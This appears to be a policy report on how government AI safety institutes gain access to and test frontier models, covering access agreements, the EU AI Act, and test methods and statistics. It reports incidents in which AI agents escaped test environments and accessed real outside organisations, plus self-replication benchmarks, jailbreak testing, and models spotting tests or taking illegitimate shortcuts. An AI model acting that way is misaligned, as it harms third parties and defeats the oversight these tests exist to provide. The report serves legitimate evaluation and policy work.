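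Finally, institutes need somewhere to run tests without causing harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had no cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard. An institute without a well-isolated network must either test a more restricted version of the model or risk similar accidents.

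### Access by agreement

By the end of 2026, governments had four main routes to a closed model.

| Route | Legal basis | Access before release | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary memoranda | Yes | No announced penalty |
| AISI's arrangements | Goodwill | Usually | No penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model | No penalty in the order |
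| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Statute | No routine right | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover |

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its predecessor had made the first such agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the older partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records the parties' intentions and gives them little to enforce in court.

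The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes, and can test in classified facilities. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period and no consequence for a company that stops cooperating.

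The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the original agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for openness about the tests. The new agreements cover more frontier companies. The lack of openness matters more now that, according to the June reports, CAISI has orders to stop publishing on leading models.

AISI's legal position is weaker. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. Companies have had their own reasons to cooperate. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and a developer would rather learn of a flaw privately from a government tester than from an attacker. A company can also tell customers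 and politicians that experts have examined its model. These are good reasons to cooperate, but they hold only as long as nobody more powerful than AISI asks the company to stop sharing its models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

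The same departments had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better defences.

The order provides for access of up to 30 days before a company plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Summaries often describe this as 30 days' access before release, but 30 days is a maximum, and a company that offered three would still be within the terms. The period also ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for this second stage, so a bank might have the model for a month or an afternoon before its launch.

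The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model, and the government's early access to it would depend entirely on CAISI's agreements.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Later in June, the government used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Companies presumably took this into account when judging how voluntary the framework was.

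The Congressional Research Service thought the framework could miss important risks if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers, and found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the order's new tasks. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't easily judge how officials have dealt with these problems.

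### Who does the testing in the United States

In May, NIST still described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, Trump's order gave the main decision to the NSA and listed NIST, CAISI's parent body, among those to consult, along with the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. But in September, the director's office asked companies to hold models back from Britain.

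CAISI has the agreements with companies and leads the unclassified tests, while the NSA decides which models are powerful enough at hacking to need special handling. The White House has a large say in who else gets access to them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI doesn't appear to make the government's most important decisions about access.

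There is a good case for involving the NSA. Its staff know how skilled attackers work and can compare a model with methods they could never describe to a standards body. CAISI has a small budget and has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the post after four days. Chris Fall replaced him in the spring, but by November the centre again had no permanent leader.

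Independent scientists can't check a classified benchmark. Officials can share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is over the threshold without learning enough to dispute the result. The NSA may also want to use the models it judges. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that hopes to use a model can still test it honestly, but it has a reason to care about more than public safety.

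### The request to withhold models from Britain

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and made it available only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute (AISI). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners, including foreign ones, access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

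AISI could still use Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable 5.1 is on general sale. But AISI had often got past safeguards before, so it had good reason to ask what a criminal who did the same could do with Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was better for testing this because its safeguards were looser.

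At first the problem seemed limited to one company. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability OpenAI rated "critical". On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

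In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior American official told Politico the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said the government was acting "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at hacking may find weaknesses in American networks, and every additional group with access adds to the risk of a leak. That could justify a short head start for American testers. AISI's accident with Mythos 5 would have been another reason for caution, though the official didn't mention it in the published remarks. The claim about a settled policy is less convincing, since AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only three weeks earlier. It could be true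 if American testers had finished with that model first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety, although neither the White House nor the companies had yet commented. AISI's later work is consistent with the report. By 1 December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, with the cyber safeguards switched off, which would have been difficult without OpenAI's help.

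Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer because Anthropic had launched it 40 days before the reversal became public.

### What the dispute cost, and what it showed

If AI abilities double every 3.6 months, they grow by only about 11% in 17 days, so AISI's general knowledge of the most advanced models stayed nearly up to date. But three new models came out in September under the American request, and AISI could no longer test them before release. It could still examine the public versions, as any customer could. If it found a serious fault, the company would have to fix it while people were already using the model.

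A permanent rule that American agencies go first would have done more damage. If they took the full 30 days and AISI then needed three to four weeks, a company would have to either launch before AISI could test the model or wait and lose nearly a month to its competitors. Testing at the same time avoids this, and the two institutes had already shown they could work together when they examined Kimi K3 in July.

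The American official's reasons had nothing to do with the quality of AISI's work. Bloomberg called AISI the best-funded government AI body in the world, but its money and skill did not protect its access, because the companies are American and need to stay on workable terms with their own government. Anthropic had seen that summer how quickly Washington could take its models off the market. Although the reversal was encouraging for Britain, the White House made that decision too.

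Parliament could make access a condition of selling advanced AI in Britain. This would help if a company was reluctant to share a model, but less if the American government forbade it to. The company would then face conflicting legal duties, and it might well stop selling in Britain rather than defy Washington.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend making AISI useful in ways that depend less on early access. For example, it could help British firms that test AI become trusted suppliers, and it could do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their developers are doing. Testers in several countries, including the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Such work might make American officials more reluctant to cut AISI off, but it would not replace early access to a model that was about to reach millions of people.

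AISI can always test open-weight models, since it can download them, so Britain has more dependable access to the best Chinese models than to the best American ones. But AISI estimated in July that the Chinese models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If an American company sold a powerful model only to approved American customers, AISI might have to wait that long to study a comparable one, and by then anybody could download it.

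### Europe's power to compel

The EU's AI Office can ask a company for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are insufficient to judge whether the company is obeying the act, the office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test models to investigate "systemic risks", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of scientists. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office first consults a board of member states' representatives. It may also discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with the company before requesting access. The request must give its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and state the fines for refusal.

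Article 92 mentions access through APIs and other technical means, including source code. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spelled out what that could involve. Officials can demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and any level of access that the company gives its own employees. They can also set a minimum connection speed and make the company switch off logging, which would solve two of the problems with an ordinary API. The regulation forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". That would seem to include safeguards that make a model refuse every test question, though the regulation doesn't specifically mention removing safeguards.

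The Commission can also appoint outside experts as testers. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it could count against some of the most experienced testers, who learned by working with those companies.

These powers are broader than anything AISI or CAISI has, but they don't entitle the AI Office to see every new model before launch. The office also has few people to exercise these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported, just before the powers took effect on 2 August, that the responsible unit had 36 staff.

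The office soon began to use its right to information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in their dealings with the office. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials had asked some of the most advanced developers about their security, how they monitor the use of their models, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

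In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, gave more detail about the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links them to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents.

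As of early December, there was no public evidence that the office had compelled a company to submit a model for testing. It had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations, so it may be preparing to do so.

### Compulsory or voluntary access

Voluntary access has the better record so far. CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, while the EU has yet to announce one under Article 92. The gap may partly reflect timing, since CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models since 2024 and the EU's powers were four months old. But some of it is likely to last, because a company with an agreement can hand over a model the day it is ready, whereas the AI Office has to consult the board and justify its request, and may have to argue with the company's lawyers.

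Companies also tend to be more helpful when they have chosen to take part. Under a legal demand, they have reason to supply only what the request names. The Commission can insist on the same access an employee has, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer odd behaviour they have noticed.

A company can withdraw voluntary access when testing matters most, for instance when a model has done something alarming or a rival is about to launch. A tester that needs a company's permission may also hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and a voluntary scheme may miss the less careful companies. Congress could make some testing compulsory. According to the Congressional Research Service, one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

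A legal power can also be useful when nobody uses it. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests had not gone to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Companies therefore have a reason to talk to officials early, and the number of compelled evaluations is a poor measure of what the power achieves.

A statutory right to test would mainly protect an institute like AISI against an uncooperative company. In September 2026 the obstacle was a foreign government, and an agreement with that government would address it more directly. A written commitment to let both institutes test new models at the same time would make the American promise of 2023 to work "in lockstep" somewhat more concrete, though a later administration could still withdraw from the commitment.

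## How an institute tests a frontier model

Even when an institute has access to a new model, it can't measure the model's risk directly. If ministers want to know whether the model would help criminals attack a hospital, no single test can tell them. Testers instead split the question into parts they can measure, and somebody then has to judge the overall risk from the results. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 advanced models, using methods ranging from automatically marked questions to experiments with human volunteers.

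### From a harm to a set of tasks

An assessment starts with a description of who might cause the harm and how. In the hospital case, the attackers might be a gang of five people with ordinary computer skills who want to lock the patient records and demand a ransom. They would have to get into the network, reach the machines that hold the records, and take control of them before staff noticed.

Testers then ask what stops such gangs now. If the gangs lack skill, a capable model could help them a lot, but even an excellent hacker would gain little from attacking a hospital that can restore its records from backups in an hour. Answering this question takes knowledge of criminals and hospitals as well as AI. A mistake here is hard to fix later, because testers may go on to precisely measure an ability whose absence never held anybody back.

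Next, staff choose tasks to represent each step. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide that the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July, advises testers to define what they want to measure before they run anything, and to state what they are leaving out. Skill at finding weaknesses in software, for example, is an abstract ability, and a test made of fifty programs with known weaknesses covers only a small sample of the places where somebody might use it. If all fifty are short and simple, a high score reveals little about how the model would perform on a hospital's large, complex systems.

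Institutes mainly use five kinds of test, and a full assessment may need several of them.

| Kind of test | What happens | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model answers hundreds of questions, usually marked by software | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowing how to do something is not the same as doing it |
| Long agent task | The model works alone, with tools, towards a goal | Planning and recovery from mistakes | Each run is expensive, so there are few of them |
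| Simulated network | The model tries to carry out a whole attack on an isolated network | Ability to link many steps together | The network is simpler than a real one |
| Controlled study | Novices attempt a task with or without the model | The model's effect on people | People are slow and costly to test |
| Safeguard test | Experts try to get help that the model should refuse | How much protection the safeguards add | The result depends on the experts' skill |

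### Question sets and human baselines

AISI has two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. The questions are open-ended and cover topics such as how to design an experiment or interpret the output of a scientific program. To put models' scores in context, AISI also gave the questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

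Models overtook the biologists in early 2024 and the chemists later that year. By late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology, which was about 60% higher than the experts' score in relative terms. On questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, a relative gain of almost 90%. In mid-2025 a model beat experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, in two of the three types of task AISI tried.

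Testers have to decide whom to compare a model with. An attacker with no training would otherwise use a search engine, so the relevant comparison for that case is with what a novice can do using one. Comparing the model with experts, such as biologists answering hard biology questions, is more useful for judging whether it could help people who already have some skill, or do their work for them.

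AISI grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years of professional experience, practitioner-level tasks three to ten years, and expert-level tasks at least ten. In early 2024 the best models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. In spring 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, and by the third quarter of that year the success rate on apprentice-level tasks had reached 50%. Progress has been much faster since then. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

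### Long tasks and simulated networks

Testers use long agent tasks to find out whether a model can use what it knows, which question sets can't measure. They give the model a goal and some tools and leave it to work. AISI's RepliBench is a set of these tasks covering the skills a model would need to copy itself onto computers it hasn't been given. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

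RepliBench also shows why testers want to see a whole chain of actions. In the third quarter of 2025, the top scores for its four stages were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for copying the model onto it, and 70% for keeping access. If those scores were the chances of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, a model would complete all four only about 22% of the time. The real chance could be higher or lower, because an early mistake might ruin the later stages or a capable model might find a way round it, so testers would need to run the complete sequence to find out.

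The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", to test models' hacking ability. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on from adapting public hacking puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring a real intruder would face. The Last Ones, the 32-step network that Mythos Preview completed in April 2026, was more realistic than a puzzle, but AISI had planted the weaknesses and arranged them in a sequence. AISI acknowledged that its networks lacked active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

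### What a model adds to a novice

The three tests above measure the model alone. A controlled study measures "uplift" by giving the same task to two groups of people, only one of which can use the model. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

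The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions, it would imply 54% in the other group, and if only 1% had, it would imply 4.5%. A ministry would probably worry far more about the first case, so a published ratio is much more useful with the underlying success rates beside it.

Someone also has to carry out feasible instructions before they cause harm. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model's help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation may overstate the model's effect, because diligent people may both consult the model more and do better work anyway.

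Controlled human studies come closest to measuring what ministers care about, which is how much a model helps a real person, but they are poorly suited to a schedule in which a new model appears every couple of months. Institutes therefore test most models with question sets and agent tasks, and have to judge from occasional human studies how far a high score translates into such help.

### Drawing out the best performance

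A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it vague instructions or too little time. To rule out the second explanation, staff reword the instructions, improve the model's tools, and let it reason for longer. This process is called elicitation.

Deciding when to stop a test is hard. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the limit on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, which tasks it can solve, and even how fast the frontier seems to move. No limit is correct for every purpose. A sensible one would depend on the attacker in the original description, because a foreign intelligence service can pay for far more attempts than a gang of five.

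Elicitation can also exaggerate ability. If testers keep adjusting their instructions until the model does well on particular tasks, the instructions may suit only those tasks. The network's guide recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. For a test with 100 tasks, that might mean three, 75 and 22. The guide describes reusing the tuning tasks for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But a final set of 22 tasks gives a rather imprecise score, so an institute with few tasks has to choose between an imprecise score and one that may be inflated by reused tasks.

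### Scoring the results

Hacking tasks are often easy to score. Testers hide a short piece of text on a protected machine, and a model that produces the text has usually completed the task, though models sometimes find an illegitimate shortcut. Scoring written work takes more judgement. AISI uses two AI models to mark laboratory instructions on a ten-point feasibility scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI then had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Models first wrote feasible instructions in late 2024.

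The network's guide recommends comparing an AI marker's scores with human marks on a representative sample. It also recommends reading transcripts (the full records of what the model did), especially for failures. A model gets the same zero whether it refused to answer, put its answer in the wrong format or didn't know what to do.

Testers also have to choose how to combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task in three runs out of ten. Its average success rate is 30%. But if each attempt has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten is

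1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

The average is the better guide to whether an office could rely on the model. The other number matters more if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed.

Much of this work runs on Inspect, software that AISI published in the spring of 2024. It sends tasks to a model, handles errors, scores the answers and keeps records, so testers don't have to write code for these steps for every test. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, from June 2026, accompanied a guide to the other infrastructure that testing needs, including places to run untrusted code and ways to audit the requests that staff send to AI companies.

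### What ten successes in twenty can show

Suppose a model completes 10 of 20 hacking tasks. Its score is 50%, but with another 20 tasks of the same kind it might have completed eight or 13. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. One common method, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples of tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate.

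An official who had set a threshold at 60% couldn't tell from this result whether the model had crossed it. Forty successes in 80 tasks would narrow the interval to between 39% and 61%, which still includes the threshold. Halving the width takes about four times as many tasks.

Small samples make it especially hard to rank models. In later tests that the AI Security Institute reported, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Wilson intervals for their success rates are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, too wide to establish that Mythos Preview was better. Both models can complete the attack, however, since a single genuine success is enough to show that ability. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. A government worried about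 a dangerous ability may care more about those few successes than about the ranking.

Repeating tasks helps less than one might expect. Suppose testers run the 20 tasks ten times each, and the model solves ten of them every time and the other ten never. Putting all 200 results into the formula would give an interval of 43% to 57%, which is too narrow because the extra runs revealed nothing about how the model would do on different tasks. AISI avoids this error by calculating a success rate for each task and treating each task as one observation. In this example, this gives an interval of about 28% to 72%, no narrower than before.

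Even a correct confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly or chose tasks unlike real attacks, the true figure could easily lie outside the interval.

### Spending test runs where they matter

Testers usually decide in advance to run every task the same number of times, which wastes runs. If a model has solved one task in all five of its first runs and another in two of five, more runs of the first will probably add little, while more runs of the second could still change the estimate a lot.

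The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect and determines during a test whether to continue. It continually estimates the model's performance on each task and each group of tasks, with a range that probably contains the true value. The statistical method combines evidence from across the group but lets tasks differ in difficulty.

The tool stops running a task, or a whole group of tasks, when the uncertainty range becomes narrower than a target the testers set beforehand. It also stops when the range is no longer changing, because more runs would cost money without reducing the uncertainty. Otherwise, the test continues to its planned end, so the most uncertain estimates get all the runs the testers budgeted for them.

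Stopping a test early is most dangerous when the model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If the task is a serious attack, that one success may be what they were looking for. The tool therefore requires more data when it estimates a success rate below 1%.

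In AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. *Knowing When to Stop*, the research paper behind the tool, describes a design of 200 tasks with ten runs each, so between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 planned runs remained. The trials used public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, where runs are short and plentiful. A test with only a dozen runs of a simulated network has far fewer runs to cut, though each one saved is worth more.

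Testers can check the tool before they rely on it by applying it to a finished test, or by running it during a full test and having it report when it would have stopped. Either way, it records the reason for each decision.

### Testing the safeguards

Testers try to find out what the model can do, often with its safeguards off. An attacker would normally have to use the public version, with its safeguards on, so testers also pose as attackers and try to get past them. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that makes a model comply with many kinds of forbidden request.

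AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find such a technique. It tested two models released six months apart with requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes for the first model, by exploiting a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new technique. AISI credited the roughly 40-fold increase to extra layers of protection at some companies and to faster repair of the faults that testers reported.

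A model with strong safeguards in one area may have weak ones in another. On one model, AISI needed five hours to break the protections against biological misuse but only ten minutes for another type of request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models' safeguards held up. Each new release therefore needs its own safeguard test, even if the previous release did well.

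The time an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards is an imperfect measure of protection. A novice would take much longer to find the same technique, but once somebody publishes it, others may be able to copy it in minutes. A model that complies with a forbidden request hasn't necessarily helped anyone, because the answer may be wrong or too technical for the person who asked. Somebody has to weigh these factors for the attacker in question.

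### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre and gave it stronger security than The Last Ones. It deliberately planted no way in, so the models had to find one without human help.

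Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the detailed results. The intervals in the table use the Wilson formula.

| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | about $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI was struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its networks before. It also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the older model's failures don't prove that it lacked the ability.

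A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after first getting into the network. The perfect score is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

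Zero Energy also had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. In April, the AI Security Institute had said it planned to test models against both stronger security and active defenders, but this test included only the stronger security. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search through but also fewer possible ways in.

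AISI nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for an attack on this kind of network from a foothold inside it, since better elicitation would only make the models faster or cheaper. It is less clearly true of a real attack, because defenders might catch a model that didn't have to hide during the test.

### Writing the judgement

Zero Energy answers one part of the question about the gang of five by showing that a model can now do much of the skilled work of an attack for roughly the price of a night in a hotel. The other parts are whether the gang could get that help and whether the hospital could withstand the attack.

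OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, and reserves a more permissive version for security professionals it has approved. Whether those safeguards would stop the gang depends on how long it takes to find a jailbreak and whether one is already circulating. A simulated network provides no evidence about the hospital's defences, so the institute would need advice from people who know how hospitals run their computers.

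A careful official might conclude, with low confidence, that the public version makes a successful attack somewhat more likely. Her confidence is low because nobody has tested the model against active defenders. A published jailbreak or an open-weight model of similar ability would raise her estimate. Another official with the same results might reasonably call the risk high, perhaps because she thinks hospitals are badly defended. The test scores aren't enough to show which official is right, but if both write down their assumptions, others can see exactly where they disagree.

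In its narrower published conclusion, AISI agreed with OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

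### How CAISI compares models

Many of CAISI's published evaluations compare Chinese models with American ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but was about eight months behind the leading American models.

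To get a single figure from so many tests, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models in an approach inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. The method estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is at the same time. A model gets more credit for solving a task that most others fail. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. In the simplest version of such a model,

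P(success) = 1 / (1 + 3^((D − A)/200))

where *A* is the model's ability and *D* is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With 200 more points it succeeds 75% of the time, and with 400 more, 90%.

With this method, an institute need not give every model the same tests. It can replace an easy benchmark with a harder one and still place new and old models on one scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both. The accuracy of the comparison depends on that overlap. When the American and British institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, NIST reported a wider uncertainty interval for Kimi K3's overall hacking ability than for other models', because the estimate came from one benchmark of 41 tasks. All 41 tested one skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks.

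A combined score also hides differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, so an overall gap of eight months needn't mean the same gap in hacking. AISI's own estimate for hacking, which included the same model, was four to seven months. The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict, but a minister who saw only the headlines might well think they did.

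CAISI also tests more than a model's raw ability. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 has separate parts on hacking, safeguards, and how secure the model is when it works as an agent.

### What the network has standardised

If a score rises from 40% in one assessment to 50% in the next, the model may have improved, or the testers may have become better at drawing out its abilities. AISI's two weeks of elicitation raised one model's score by almost as much without any change to the model. A government that revises its judgement at every release needs to know which happened. The simplest way to find out is to run an older model again with the new set-up, but testers can do this only if they kept a full record of the old set-up and the company still offers the model.

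The network's July guide is largely about making such comparisons possible. It recommends that testers always mark answers by the same criteria. Because a prompt that suits one model may work poorly with another, the guide allows different instructions when the aim is to find each model's best performance, as long as testers document them.

It also asks testers to number each version of a test, keep full logs with the exact model, provider, settings and code version, record whether safeguards were on, and report a margin of error. It recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores, because a provider may run a model in a degraded form that makes it look weaker than it is.

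*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) is a voluntary guide for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The network's guide builds on draft practices for automated benchmarks that CAISI (2026) had released by February, so testers on both sides of the Atlantic now have similar advice.

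The guide covers only automatically marked tests that already exist, mostly question sets. It leaves out safeguard tests, studies of novices and the interpretation of results, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of long agent tasks. Many of its recommendations would still help with a test like Zero Energy, but the network has no agreed method for the tests that produce the most alarming findings, or for turning any finding into a judgement of risk. The AI Security Institute also said that how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, as opposed to the model inside it, was an open question.

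Even with common methods, a test becomes less useful once every leading model gets full marks, as they have on AISI's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026. It can no longer show which model is ahead or how fast abilities are growing. Institutes therefore have to keep replacing their tests, while keeping enough of the old ones to compare new results with earlier ones. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which needed a successor after its first use.

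## Where testing falls behind or misleads

When every leading model gets full marks on a test, the testers know they need a harder one. Other faults are easier to miss because the score doesn't show them. A model may fail a task because it had too little time, or behave well because it recognised the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. A government's risk assessment has the same weakness, even if officials revise it often.

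### Tests that models outgrow

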